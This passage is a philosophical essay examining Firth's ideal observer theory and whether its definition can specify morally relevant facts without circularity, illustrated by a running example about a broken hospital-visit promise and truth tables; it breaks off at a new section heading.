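# Firth's ideal observer and the choice of morally relevant facts in an artificial version

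## Firth's definition of the ideal observer

An ideal observer theory is an account of what moral statements mean, or of what makes them true. According to such a theory, whether an act is right or wrong depends on how an imagined judge who knows everything about the case and has none of the biases that distort human judgments would react to it. The theory belongs to metaethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with the nature of moral claims rather than with which acts are wrong. The American philosopher Roderick Firth set out its best-known version in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952; some catalogues give 1951).

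Before Firth, Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith explored ideal observer theories in eighteenth-century Scotland, as Harman notes in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator* (1986). Hume and Smith imagined a spectator who shares the human point of view. Firth idealized the observer much further, and Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes his remark that any plausible account of the ideal observer will be "a partial description of God". More recently, philosophers have proposed computer systems that would approximate such an observer. How closely a machine could do so depends on what Firth included in his definition.

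### The form of the analysis

Firth's analysis is a pattern for translating moral statements. On Firth's view, a statement of the form "x is P", where P is an ethical word such as "right" or "wrong", means that any ideal observer "would react to x in such and such a way under such ...". Firth deliberately leaves the reaction and the conditions unspecified, because the pattern is meant to fit all ethical words and different words correspond to different reactions.

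Suppose that Ruth promised to visit her friend Daniel in hospital on Sunday afternoon but went to a football match instead. A neighbour says that it was wrong of her to break the promise. Here x is Ruth's breaking of the promise, P is "wrong", the reaction is, say, disapproval, and the condition is that the observer is contemplating the act. So the neighbour's statement means that any ideal observer who contemplated what Ruth did would disapprove of it. Such an observer would know that Daniel had put off another visitor because he expected Ruth, that he spent the afternoon watching the door, and that Ruth remembered the promise when she left for the match. If the observer would disapprove, the neighbour's statement is true. Suppose instead that Ruth set out for the hospital but missed visiting hours because she stopped to pull a child out of a canal. An ideal observer would presumably not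 disapprove of that, in which case the neighbour's statement would be false.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, is explicit that, under the theory, the observer's attitude constitutes the rightness or wrongness of an act. The observer's disapproval is not evidence that the act was already wrong, because the act has no wrongness apart from that disapproval.

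The word "would" also matters because no ideal observer exists, and Firth did not need one to exist. Suppose he had written that every ideal observer *does* disapprove of x, or ∀s (O(s) → D(s, x)), where O(s) means "s is an ideal observer" and D(s, x) means "s disapproves of x". If nothing satisfies O, this formula is true of every act, because there is no ideal observer who fails to disapprove. Every act would then be wrong and, by the same reasoning, every act would also be right. Firth's version is a counterfactual: if someone were an ideal observer and contemplated x, that person would disapprove. The word "any" adds that this must hold of whichever ideal observer we imagine (whether two of them could react differently is a separate difficulty).

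Ben-Moshe points out that Firth used the observer to analyse the *meaning* of moral words, while Richard Brandt, who debated the theory with him in the 1950s, later used a similar figure mainly as a standard for telling correct moral judgments from incorrect ones. Firth's claim is more ambitious and easier to attack. Ruth's neighbour has probably never thought about an omniscient judge, so it may seem odd to say that her remark is about one. A defender can reply that people often use words competently without being able to analyse them correctly, and that the better test is what would make the neighbour take her remark back.

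### Five features

Firth described his analysis with five adjectives, and he used some of them in a sense of his own.

Firth's analysis is absolutist. As Campbell explains in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018), Firth called an analysis relativist if it essentially contains words like "I" or "my", whose meaning shifts with the speaker, and absolutist if it does not. The term does not imply that moral rules have no exceptions. Suppose the neighbour says that Ruth acted wrongly and Ruth's brother denies it. If "that was wrong" meant "I disapprove of that", as a rival proposal holds, each would be truly reporting a feeling and they would not contradict each other. On Firth's analysis they are talking about the same observers, and at most one of them is right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) treats this account of disagreement as the theory's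 chief advantage over other accounts that tie moral truth to somebody's state of mind.

Firth's definition is dispositional. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water, because being soluble means that it would dissolve if it did. Harman makes the comparison with colours. On a familiar view, being red means looking red to normal viewers in daylight, and a red tomato is still red in a dark cupboard.

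Firth's definition is objectivist in the sense that moral statements could be true even if no minds existed. For example, "It was wrong of Ruth to break her promise" would still be true after the last human died. Some philosophers use "subjectivist" for any theory that links moral statements to actual or possible attitudes, and Firth is a subjectivist only in that sense.

Firth's analysis of wrongness is relational. On his account, to call an act wrong is to relate it to the reactions of a possible observer, much as to call a mushroom poisonous is to relate it to the creatures that might eat it.

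Firth's definition is also empirical, if Firth can describe the observer and its reaction without using any ethical words. Whether Ruth acted wrongly is then a question of psychological fact about how a being of a certain description would respond, even though nobody can run the experiment. The condition is easy to break. For example, Kawall considers a version in which an act is right if an omniscient and *virtuous* observer would *deem it right*. There may be good reasons to prefer that version, but it would not be empirical in this sense, because "virtuous" and "right" are ethical words.

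### The six characteristics

Firth based his list of characteristics on how people discredit moral verdicts, including their own, rather than on what a perfect being would be like. People who do this object that the judge did not know all the facts, had something to gain, or had previously said the opposite. The ideal observer is a judge against whom nobody could bring any of these complaints. Brandt considered this a merit of Firth's account. In a list that Kawall reproduces, he credits the theory with explaining why we value the advice of knowledgeable, impartial and consistent people, and why we abandon our earlier opinions once we trace them to self-interest, inconsistency or missing information.

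Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. This rules out ignorance, the fault people most often point to when they challenge a moral judgment, as in "You would not be so easy on Ruth if you knew how long Daniel waited." Firth gave the observer every non-ethical fact because he saw no way to pick out the relevant ones without arguing in a circle. The observer knows that Ruth promised, that she remembered and that Daniel was miserable, but his knowledge does not include the fact that her act was wrong. If it did, his disapproval would only reflect a wrongness that was already there, and the analysis would not explain wrongness.

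Firth also required the observer to be omnipercipient, that is, able to picture the facts vividly and all together, because a judge can know a fact and still fail to take it in. Ruth's brother, for example, may know that Daniel lay alone for six hours without imagining what that was like. Firth noticed that we sometimes disqualify ourselves from judging a question because we cannot properly imagine what it involves. He also cited moralists who blame "lack of imagination" for many crimes, and who suggest that we treat strangers worse than brothers partly because we picture their joys and sorrows less clearly. Firth's observer must picture every actual fact, and the consequences of every act open to the agent, "just as vividly as he would if he were actually perceiving them all".

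Campbell, who defends a rival theory with a benevolent observer, doubts that so much imagination is necessary. He sees a moral point only in imagining what an experience is like for the person who has it, not in imagining things in general. Daniel's loneliness, for example, seems worth imagining, but the pattern on the hospital curtains does not. He also argues that a judge who already cares about people can manage with plain knowledge. A friend of his who loathes beetroot will buy him beetroot chips without trying to imagine enjoying them, because the friend knows that Campbell likes them and wishes him well. The example is persuasive for Campbell's own observer, who by definition cares about everyone's welfare. It is a weaker objection to Firth, whose observer has no such concern built in and may need to imagine Daniel's afternoon vividly in order to respond to it. But Campbell is surely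 right that imagination guarantees nothing by itself, since a vivid imagination would help a vindictive person work out how to hurt people.

The requirement that the ideal observer be disinterested rules out judges with a stake in the case, such as Ruth's brother in a dispute between Ruth and Daniel. The observer has no interest in particular persons or things *as such*. The brother wants Ruth to escape blame, but he would lose that wish if he learned that the woman in the story was a stranger in exactly Ruth's position, so his wish is about Ruth as such. A disinterested observer need not be indifferent, because the requirement allows wishes that don't depend on who is involved, such as a wish that sick people should have company. Being impartial also doesn't commit the observer to condemning partiality in others. Kawall, drawing on the philosopher Cynthia Stark, thinks it entirely possible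 that an impartial and omniscient observer would approve of someone who favours the people she loves. If Ruth stayed at home with a feverish daughter, the observer could side with her without having any special attachment to the daughter.

Someone with nothing to gain from a verdict may still be unfit to give it. A person who has disliked Ruth for years, for example, may be eager to find her guilty. Firth therefore also requires the observer to be dispassionate, which means free of emotions about particular people or things as such. Personal hatred and jealousy are obvious cases. We criticize this fault when we say, "You're only saying that because you're angry with her." Jonathan Harrison, in a 1956 commentary on the theory, thought the requirement was a mistake and preferred Adam Smith's spectator, in whom sympathy arouses passion. His objection would be strong if Firth had excluded all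 emotion, but Firth's definition is narrower. The observer could presumably feel for any patient waiting in a hospital bed, provided that it makes no difference to him that the patient is Daniel.

Firth considered love and compassion, which many people would rank among the ideal observer's most important traits, but left them out of his definition. In a passage Campbell quotes at length, he granted that a loving person may be the better *person*, but was not inclined to think that love by itself makes anyone a better *judge*. He thought a judge gains from love and compassion the knowledge and disinterestedness that tend to go with them, and the observer already has those. Later writers have often missed this. R. M. Hare, for example, cited Firth when he described an observer who is impartial between all the parties and equally benevolent to them, and Campbell corrects this reading.

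Consistency is a more modest requirement. The observer reacts to the same act in the same way whenever he contemplates it. A human judge may dismiss Ruth's broken promise as unimportant on Monday and condemn it on Thursday after a bad night's sleep, despite having learned nothing new. This inconsistency casts doubt on both verdicts. But a judge can also be consistently wrong, so consistency only helps if he has the other characteristics too.

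Finally, the observer is in other respects a normal human being. The other characteristics correct a human judge by adding powers or restraints, while this one keeps the rest of the judge's psychology ordinary. Without it, a being that knew every fact, pictured each one and had no personal stake in any of them might feel nothing about Ruth and Daniel. Campbell observes that Firth gave his observer no cares or desires of its own, and that ordinary human psychology presumably has to supply them. The requirement also rules out an abnormal temperament. We would not trust a psychopath's view of the hospital visit even if he had all the facts and no connection with either party.

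The requirement that the observer be "normal" is also the weakest point in the definition. Richard Henson objected in 1956 that he saw no reason why Firth's observer should approve of people's being happy rather than unhappy. Someone who enjoys misery in general, no matter whose, could meet the other requirements. He could be omniscient, and his imagination would only add to his pleasure. He would have no interest in particular persons as such and no emotions about them as such, and he could be consistent. Only the word "normal" excludes him. Campbell imagines an accident that kills everyone except the sadists, who would then be the normal ones. One could reply by fixing "normal" to human beings as they actually are now, so that later changes in the population make no difference. But David Lewis admitted, of his own similar theory of value, that our dispositions might have been different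 from the start, and we might have valued "seasickness and petty sleaze". Lewis found this disturbing but kept his theory. Campbell does not think the objection decisive either, but he sensibly concludes that if we want normal people because they have some particular good trait that sadists lack, it would be better to name the trait. He suggests benevolence, which Firth had left out of his definition.

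In 1971 Harrison raised a more general doubt about how the observer's characteristics are chosen. He asked why the observer should be dispassionate or consistent, unless because we already approve of these traits. If that is the reason, we are "rigging the election" by adjusting the judge until he approves of what we approve of. Campbell avoids this objection by openly offering his theory as a revision of our moral concepts, to be judged by how well it serves. Firth cannot do this, because he was analysing the concepts people already have. He can reply, however, that his list records a practice. People withdraw confidence from ignorant, partial and inconsistent moral judges, and one can report this fact without adding a moral opinion. That seems a fair answer for most of the list. It is less convincing for "otherwise normal", because the practice there is much vaguer and it is therefore more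 tempting to define normality by its results.

### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

A common complaint about the ideal observer theory is that it is useless because nobody can do what the ideal observer does. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, explaining why Hume did not adopt such a standard, argued that people cannot take up the ideal observer's position or even begin to anticipate his reactions. If each of us guesses at the subtle and long-term effects of an act, our guesses about the observer's reactions will differ exactly as our guesses about the effects do, leaving us without a common standard.

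Part of this complaint rests on a misunderstanding, which Stark identified in 1997 in a passage that Kawall quotes: "Nowhere does Firth recommend that people try to emulate the ideal observer". Firth's theory is about what makes a moral statement true, not how people should find out whether it is true. Similarly, the temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of its molecules, but we can measure it with a thermometer without tracking them. Ruth need not pretend to be omniscient on Sunday morning. She can telephone Daniel and ask how much he is counting on her, or ask a blunt friend whether her excuse is a good one. Marilyn Friedman, a critic of ideal observers, recommends this kind of conversation because people are bad at detecting their own prejudices, and Kawall accepts her advice. If talking to others exposes bias, it brings our judgments closer to the observer's, so a supporter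 of Firth has good reason to encourage it.

Kawall answers the rest of the complaint by arguing that a decent and reasonably informed person can reliably predict how an ideal observer would react in ordinary cases, just as we can predict how a bat will react to an obstacle without having echolocation ourselves, provided we have a reliable method. We can easily guess, for example, that torture would displease such an observer. There will be hard cases where we lack crucial information and get the answer wrong, but utilitarians and Kantians have hard cases too, and few philosophers now think that knowledge requires certainty. Ben-Moshe is sceptical about some of these proposals, and also doubts whether the verdicts of such a remote being would give anyone a motive to act on them.

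The comparison with bats is imperfect because zoologists can release a bat and check their prediction of its flight, whereas nobody has ever recorded an ideal observer's reaction. Confidence that a judgment matches the observer's must therefore come from another source, probably Firth's own list of the observer's characteristics. One can check whether the person who made the judgment was ignorant of something, failed to imagine it, had a stake in the outcome, was angry, or would have judged differently the day before.

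## Why the definition cannot say which facts are morally relevant

Firth made the ideal observer omniscient because he thought that requiring knowledge of only the morally relevant facts, those that bear on whether an act is right or wrong, would make the definition circular. The narrower requirement would make the observer much less godlike, and it seems natural because people often distinguish relevant from irrelevant ignorance. Nobody would hold it against the verdict of Ruth's neighbour that she does not know who refereed the football match, but they would if she did not know that Daniel had telephoned on Saturday to release Ruth from the promise.

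### The argument

1. An act is wrong if any ideal observer who contemplated it would disapprove of it. This is Firth's analysis of "wrong", with disapproval filled in as the reaction.
2. Suppose that an ideal observer need know only the morally relevant facts.
3. A fact is morally relevant to an act if it bears on whether the act is right or wrong.
4. From 2 and 3, nobody can explain what an ideal observer is without using the words "right" and "wrong".
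5. But step 1 was meant to explain "wrong" by means of the ideal observer.
6. So the definition uses the notion that it should explain.

Written out in full, "Ruth acted wrongly" would mean that anyone who was disinterested, dispassionate and so on, and who knew every fact bearing on whether Ruth acted wrongly, would disapprove of what she did. Readers who already understand "wrong" may well agree, but the definition would not explain the word to anyone else, because they could not tell whether the observer needs to know about the promise or about the referee.

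Philosophers can use the phrase "morally relevant facts" without trouble when they are not defining right and wrong. Derek Parfit, for example, called an act wrong in the "fact-relative" sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for an agent who knew all the morally relevant facts. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes someone who selfishly takes a baby's candy, which happens to be poisonous, and so saves the baby's life. The poison is plainly a relevant fact, and Parfit can say so because he takes the ordinary sense of "wrong" as given and uses it to define the fact-relative sense. Firth is trying to explain the ordinary sense, so he cannot take it as given.

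Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose a computer program that would advise people on moral choices, and they compare it with Firth's observer. They say Firth avoided a criterion of moral relevance because any such criterion would assume a certain definition of morality and so beg the question of what a right moral judgment is.

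Firth himself raised the worry about relevance, in a passage that Campbell quotes. He wrote that "a concept of relevance cannot be employed in defining an ideal observer". He explained that calling a piece of knowledge irrelevant to an act means that the observer's dispositions towards the act would be the same with or without it. Because relevance is defined in terms of the ideal observer, using it to define him would be circular.

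Firth objects to the concept of moral relevance, so one could try to meet his objection by replacing "morally relevant" with a rule that sorts facts in non-moral language. That replacement would not meet the objection from Giubilini and Savulescu, who reject the rule itself on the ground that whoever writes it has already taken a side in ethics.

### Two other circles

It is easy to confuse this argument with two others that also accuse an ideal observer theory of circularity.

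One circle concerns moral knowledge. Firth avoids it by giving the observer only non-ethical facts, but the same mistake can return in another form. Ben-Moshe points out that we cannot define the observer's conditions as whatever conditions lead people to the right results. Such an observer might know no moral facts, but we would need a list of right answers to recognize him. The circle about relevance is harder to spot because the moral notion is in the instruction for choosing the facts, while every fact the observer learns may be ordinary, such as that Ruth promised, that she remembered, or that Daniel waited.

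The other circle concerns the observer's reactions. Firth's formula doesn't specify the reaction, and an observer with an otherwise normal mind would react to Ruth's Sunday in many ways. He might find her excuse funny or the match dull. Only the reactions that Firth calls ethically significant can bear on wrongness. If "ethically significant" just means "of the kind that makes acts right or wrong", the definition is circular again, however much the observer knows. The problem is worse if the reaction is the judgment "that was wrong". The essay *By Which It May Be Judged* attacks definitions of this kind with an invented word: "Fzeem is what everyone thinks is fzeem." Nobody could learn from that sentence what fzeem is. The essay adds that the same sentence about fairness or numbers seems to make sense only because readers already have the idea in mind.

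To avoid circularity, a theorist has to describe the reaction in psychological terms. Campbell counts every attitude of the observer except those whose only standard of correctness is truth. This excludes beliefs and keeps desires and cares, without any ethical vocabulary. Campbell can use such a broad description because his observer has the simplest psychology that allows for knowledge, rationality and benevolence, and presumably has no sense of humour. Firth's observer is otherwise a normal human being, so on this description his amusement at Ruth's excuse would count too. Firth needs a narrower description, perhaps of disapproval as a feeling that people recognize in themselves and that makes them cold towards the offender. It is an open question whether anyone can describe that feeling fully without mentioning the thought that somebody did wrong, and the observer's omniscience does not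 help to answer it.

### Naming the facts in non-moral words

The most direct way to rescue the modest requirement is to replace "morally relevant" with a description that contains no moral words. The obvious candidate is "effects on welfare". The observer would then know only how an act affects the happiness and suffering of everyone concerned. Those effects are a matter for psychology and medicine, so the definition would no longer be circular.

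Suppose Ruth promises her dying aunt, with no one else in the room, that she will keep the aunt's letters. A week after the funeral she burns them. The aunt can no longer mind, and nobody ever finds out. Some moral theories condemn Ruth because she gave her word. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare, may see nothing wrong with what she did. An observer who knows only the effects on welfare does not know about the promise, so he cannot disapprove of Ruth for breaking it. Limiting his knowledge in this way settles the dispute in the utilitarian's favor before he reacts to anything. This is what Giubilini and Savulescu mean by begging the question.

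Other short lists have the same defect. An observer who knows only what the agent intended cannot consider consequences, and one who knows only what happens after the act cannot consider past promises, debts and favours. Adding facts can make the list fair to more theories, but each addition brings it closer to the list of all facts, which is where Firth started.

Campbell concludes that welfare is the only basic moral value by making his observer care about welfare, not by hiding the other facts from the observer. He argues openly for that choice, so anyone who thinks promises matter in themselves can at least see where to disagree with him.

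### Knowing enough

Brandt suggested a subtler solution in an exchange with Firth in the mid-1950s, which Campbell reconstructs. He started with a person who is disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal, without specifying what that person knows. The ideal observer is then defined as a person of this sort who knows all the facts that would affect his reaction if he were vividly aware of them. This definition uses no moral terms and does not obviously favour any moral theory.

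Firth replied that Brandt's test picks out the wrong facts. He imagined an observer who knows that a man and woman are not married but does not know that they are engaged. The observer then learns that the man has married someone else. His reaction does not change, because he does not know that the man has broken a promise. By Brandt's test, the wedding is therefore irrelevant, even though the man broke his promise by marrying someone else. Firth thought that one could make any fact count as irrelevant in this way, by choosing a set of true beliefs with a suitable gap in it.

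Firth's reply to Brandt is good, but in it he retreats from his earlier position. He had said it was evident that a concept of relevance could not go into the definition. He no longer argues that such a definition is circular, only that it gives the wrong results, which better drafting might fix.

One improvement is to require that the observer know enough for no further facts to change his reaction. Let F be the set of all non-ethical facts, let K be the part of F that he knows, and let R(K) be his reaction to the act when he knows K. He knows enough if

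R(K ∪ S) = R(K) for every set S of further facts.

S must be able to contain several facts at once. In Firth's example, learning of the wedding alone makes no difference, and learning of the engagement alone may make none, but learning of both makes a difference. If we added facts only one at a time, we would declare the observer well informed too early.

With the condition stated this way, S can also be the set of all the remaining facts. Then K ∪ S is F, so R(K) = R(F), and an observer who knows enough reacts exactly as an omniscient observer would. He may know far less, and the definition contains no moral words, so in this sense omniscience is dispensable. But the gain is small. Firth's definition is shorter and gives the same verdicts, and showing that a set of facts is enough requires showing that the remaining facts would not alter the reaction, which amounts to knowing how the omniscient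 observer would react.

This also explains why the word "relevant" often doesn't make similar theories circular. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on the view that what is valuable for a person depends on the attitudes she would have if she were idealized in some way, lists "full access to all relevant information" among the possible idealizations. If relevant information is information that would affect her attitudes, the definition is of Brandt's kind and is not circular, but it is circular if relevant information is information that bears on what is really valuable.

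Ben-Moshe deliberately leaves open which facts are relevant. The impartial spectator he takes from Adam Smith needs more knowledge in some situations than in others, and he considers this a strength. He compares this to Bernard Williams's account of reasons for action, which depends on what would motivate a person who had no false beliefs and "all the true beliefs pertaining to the action". Here "pertaining to" means "relevant to". Ben-Moshe can accept some vagueness because he uses the spectator mainly as a standard of correct judgment. Firth wanted to define "wrong", so a moral notion hidden in "pertaining" would be a more serious problem for him.

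### Living with the circle

John McDowell and David Wiggins would not object to a circular account. In the passage that Campbell quotes, McDowell compares value with colour. We can understand what redness is only through the experience of seeing red. He then notes that a red thing causes a certain experience, while a virtue also *merits* a certain attitude, such as admiration. Wiggins says, similarly, that a good thing is the kind of thing that arouses approval or makes it appropriate. "Merit" and "appropriate" are evaluative words, so somebody who lacked the idea of value could not learn it from either formula.

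Neither philosopher intends it to. The statement that red things are those that look red to normal viewers in daylight is circular, but people who know what red is can still learn from it that redness depends on human eyesight in a way that squareness does not. A person can check in the dark, with a ruler, whether a table is square. Similarly, the claim that wrong acts merit disapproval implies that a creature incapable of disapproval could not fully grasp what wrongness is. That is a substantial claim, and some philosophers deny it. A follower of McDowell could therefore say that an act is wrong if it merits disapproval from someone who knows the morally relevant facts, without treating the use of "relevant" as a flaw.

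Campbell doubts that "merits" adds anything. He argues that once we have fully described the observer, what it is fitting for the observer to value is simply what the observer would value. He also describes a difficulty for T. M. Scanlon's version of the idea, on which an attitude is fitting if there is sufficient reason for it. If the devil offers to make you rich for admiring him, you have an excellent reason to admire him, but he is no more admirable than before. To exclude the money as a reason of the wrong kind, Scanlon must say which considerations bear on whether someone is admirable, and this raises the question of relevance again. Campbell reports that Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way, seeing no adequate solution, treat fittingness as basic and do not explain it in terms of reasons.

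It seems that circular accounts can be informative but that Firth still cannot use one. If he included "merits" or "morally relevant" in the definition, his analysis would no longer be empirical, and he would be defending McDowell's theory instead of his own.

### Relevance as a result of the theory

Firth cannot use moral relevance to define the ideal observer, but he can derive an account of it from his definition. The passage in which he rejects the concept already contains this account. The ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact, and a fact is morally relevant to an act if it affects how he would react to that act. This is not circular, because the definition of the observer does not mention relevance.

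Brandt saw this as a merit of Firth's theory. In the list of merits that Kawall reproduces, Brandt says the theory lets us regard "all the facts which on reflection we take to be relevant" as really relevant. He adds that it has an advantage over the emotive theory because it can give "a satisfactory analysis of 'ethical relevance'".

The emotive theory holds that moral statements express the speaker's feelings and serve to influence other people's. On a simple version, a fact supports a moral statement if mentioning the fact would move the listener. Suppose the neighbour wants to turn a friend against Ruth and mentions that Ruth once beat the friend's sister to a job. This may work, but the job has nothing to do with the hospital visit. Firth can explain why it is irrelevant. A disinterested observer has no stake in the sister's career, so the lost job would not affect his view of the broken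 promise. A fact can move a particular listener without being relevant, and people who argue about ethics clearly think this happens.

Brandt's other remark is more optimistic, but the theory matches our reflective sense of what is relevant only if the observer's reactions match it, and the definition doesn't guarantee that they will. Kawall considers whether an ideal observer's view of a white lie might vary with the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri. If it did, the theory would make that weather morally relevant to the lie, however strange we found it. Kawall replies that nobody has given any reason to expect such a reaction. This reply is convincing if the observer has an otherwise normal human mind, so Firth's theory of relevance depends heavily on the vague requirement that the observer be otherwise normal.

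### Changing the case, not the observer's knowledge

Firth did not explain "makes a difference" carefully enough. He compares the observer's dispositions with and without a piece of *knowledge*. His theory does not allow this comparison, taken literally, because an observer who lacked some knowledge would not be omniscient and so would not be ideal.

It also gives absurd results. An observer might know everything about Ruth's Sunday except that she made a promise. He would still know what she wrote in her diary, what Daniel told the nurse and what both of them remember. From this he would work out that Ruth had promised, and he would disapprove just as before. The promise would then count as irrelevant, because taking away his knowledge of it did not change his disapproval.

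If we start, as Brandt did, from an observer who knows very little, we make the opposite mistake. When such an observer learns that Ruth wrote "promised D. I'd come Sunday" in her diary, he will conclude that she promised and begin to disapprove. The diary entry has changed his reaction, so by this test it is morally relevant. But the entry is only evidence of the promise. If Ruth's act was wrong, it was wrong because she broke her promise to Daniel, and it would have been equally wrong if she had never kept a diary.

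We can avoid both mistakes by varying the case and letting the observer know everything about each version. If Ruth promised but wrote nothing down, the observer knows about the promise directly, so he still disapproves. If she wrote the entry but never promised, perhaps because she planned to and lost her nerve, he knows that too and does not disapprove. His disapproval therefore depends on the promise, not on the entry.

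The other facts have to stay fixed during the comparison. Suppose Ruth would have forgotten the promise without her diary. We judge people who forget differently from people who remember and don't care, so the fact that she remembered is relevant. The diary entry might seem relevant too, but it isn't once we list her remembering as a separate fact and hold it constant.

### Two tables

Changing one fact in one version of a case is still not enough, because facts can depend on each other. Suppose Daniel's cousin threatened to smash Ruth's car windows unless she promised to visit on Sunday. Ruth either promised or refused, and in both cases she went to the match. The reactions below are guesses at what an ideal observer would feel, and anyone who would guess differently can run the same test.

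| Did Ruth promise to visit? | Did the cousin threaten her to get the promise? | Observer's reaction to her going to the match |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Disapproves |
| Yes | Yes | Does not disapprove |
| No | No | Does not disapprove |
| No | Yes | Does not disapprove |

If Ruth promised, the threat matters a great deal, because a promise made under duress does not bind her. If she never promised, there is no promise for the duress to excuse her from, so the threat does not affect the observer's view of how she spent her Sunday, though he may think very badly of the cousin. Someone who tested the threat only in the versions without a promise would wrongly conclude that duress is irrelevant to broken promises. Firth's example of the engaged man raised the same problem for Brandt, because a fact can seem irrelevant when another fact is missing.

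Facts can also hide each other when both are present. Some months later Daniel is home again, and Ruth has promised his wife not to play any more practical jokes. At dinner Ruth pulls his chair away as he sits down, and he breaks his wrist.

| Did Ruth break a promise? | Did she injure Daniel? | Observer's reaction to the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Disapproves |
| Yes | No | Disapproves |
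| No | Yes | Disapproves |
| No | No | Does not disapprove |

The top row shows what happened. If there had been no promise, the observer would still disapprove because of the injured wrist, and if there had been no injury, he would still disapprove because of the promise. If we tested each fact by removing it alone from the actual case, we would have to say that neither was relevant, which would leave his disapproval unexplained. The lower rows explain it by showing that the promise decides his reaction when there is no injury, and the injury decides it when there is no promise.

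One could object that the observer would disapprove more strongly when Ruth both broke her word and hurt someone, so removing either fact would at least soften his reaction. That is plausible here, and a test that records the strength of the reaction will detect more relevant facts than one that records only yes or no. But it could still miss some. If two facts were each enough to justify an action fully, for example, removing one would leave the approval as strong as before.

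Campbell noticed the same problem and revised Brandt's proposal to deal with it. In his example, a husband gives his wife lilies. They make her smile because they show that he cares, and they make her laugh because lilies played a part in a funny episode years ago. The observer knows both facts and wants the husband to give her the lilies. If the observer no longer knows that she will smile, he still wants this because she will laugh. If he then loses that knowledge too, his desire changes. When Campbell removes the two facts in the opposite order, the desire changes only when the observer loses the knowledge that she will smile. Campbell counts a fact as relevant if removing it changes the reaction at some point in some order.

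This handles Firth's example of the engaged man, because in at least one order the observer learns of the engagement before the wedding. But Campbell, like Brandt, varies what the observer knows, so evidence such as Ruth's diary entry would still count as relevant. That hardly matters for his own purpose, since he wants to make sure that the observer knows enough, and a few superfluous facts do no harm. But his list would be too long as an account of which facts make an act wrong.

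The tables suggest a definition that keeps Campbell's repair and excludes mere evidence. A fact on a list of facts about a case is morally relevant if, for at least one combination of the other facts, adding or removing it changes the reaction of an observer who knows everything about each version of the case.

To apply this definition fully, one has to consider every combination of facts. Each fact can be present or absent, so three facts give 8 versions and n facts give 2ⁿ. To test a single fact, one compares pairs of versions that differ only in that fact, which takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons, or two for each fact in the tables above. Ten facts give 1,024 versions and 512 comparisons for each fact, and twenty give 1,048,576 versions. The real number may be lower because some combinations are impossible. For example, Ruth cannot remember a promise she never made. Campbell's method of going through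 different orders is far more laborious. By his count, three facts would give 40,320 orderings, although the eight combinations contain all the information needed.

Campbell says he never meant anyone to carry out his procedure, and that not even an ideal agent could finish it if there are infinitely many facts. His account requires only that each comparison have a definite answer, whether or not anyone works it out. Firth's theory likewise can make a fact relevant without giving anyone a practical way to discover that it is.

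## Whether knowing every fact shows which facts matter

Firth could not put a criterion of relevance into his definition without making it circular, so he relied on omniscience. An observer who knows every non-ethical fact about Ruth's Sunday cannot have missed a relevant one. But he also knows how many bricks are in the hospital. His disapproval presumably depends only on Daniel's six hours, and omniscience does not explain why, since he knows both facts equally well.

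### What stands out to a mind that sees everything

The moral philosopher Margaret Urban Walker raised this difficulty in 1991, in a passage that Kawall quotes. She grants that God sees everything, but asks how we should imagine "the salience and priority for God of what God sees" and what God's priorities would have to do with our morality.

A human judge's ignorance partly determines which facts he treats as relevant. Ruth's neighbour knows perhaps a dozen things about that Sunday, and Daniel's wait stands out among them. Firth's observer knows every fact and pictures each as vividly as if he were perceiving it, so none can stand out for him by being better known or more vivid than the others. If any do, it must be because of what he cares about.

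Walker prefers to think about close friends, loving parents, good teachers, counsellors and anthropologists in the field, who are skilled at finding out what a situation is like for the people in it. Much of their skill lies in choosing what to find out. A perceptive friend of Daniel's would ask whether anyone else came to see him, not what was on the lunch menu. Kawall replies, correctly, that a supporter of Firth can use these people's methods. But an omniscient being never has to decide what to ask, so describing one doesn't explain how good questioners choose their questions.

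Kawall's main answer to Walker is his example of the white lie and the weather on Alpha Centauri. He admits that an ideal observer might react to that weather, but he compares this to the possibility that an evil demon feeds us false experiences. We cannot rule the demon out, but few philosophers conclude that we know nothing. Kawall thinks we can likewise ignore the observer's possible reaction if we have no reason to expect it.

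This is a good answer to a sceptic who doubts that we can know the observer's reactions, but it doesn't answer Walker, who wants to know what gives the observer one set of priorities rather than another. We expect him to care about the person who hears the lie rather than about a distant storm because we picture him as decent, but Firth's definition does not mention decency.

### Virtuous people as a guide

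Kawall mentions the question of which facts are morally relevant when he discusses a version of the theory in which the observer is virtuous as well as omniscient. He argues that compassionate and honest people do not treat bizarre facts as morally relevant, so we have no reason to think that a virtuous ideal observer would. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and in 1933 opened a house in New York for the homeless. She knew a great deal about poverty, and there is no evidence that she considered the motion of comets in a distant galaxy before deciding whom to help. Kawall places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that she would have done so if she had known more.

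The problem with this evidence is how we pick the exemplars. If Day had chosen whom to feed by the position of comets, Kawall would not have used her as an example of virtue, so it is unsurprising that moral exemplars ignore comets. We could try to identify exemplars without looking at which facts they respond to. Linda Zagzebski, whom Kawall quotes, describes them as knowledgeable people who have peace of mind and whom others consult for advice. But a calm, well-informed gangster might fit that description. Zagzebski adds that the exemplar's advice turns out to be correct, which may exclude the gangster, but only if we already have some idea of what correct advice is.

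The problem is more serious if "virtuous" is part of the definition. A compassionate person is moved by other people's suffering, and an honest person cares whether what she says is true. Calling the observer compassionate and honest therefore specifies some of the facts that will move him. This reintroduces the relevance criterion through the observer's character rather than through a restriction on his knowledge.

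Kawall acknowledges that the virtuous version needs an independent account of the virtues. The dissertation *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* identifies ideal observers by whether they have characteristics "considered ideal". This need not be circular, because whether somebody considers a characteristic ideal is an ordinary psychological fact. But then the people whose ideals we consult would indirectly decide which facts matter.

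### Excluding influences by their form

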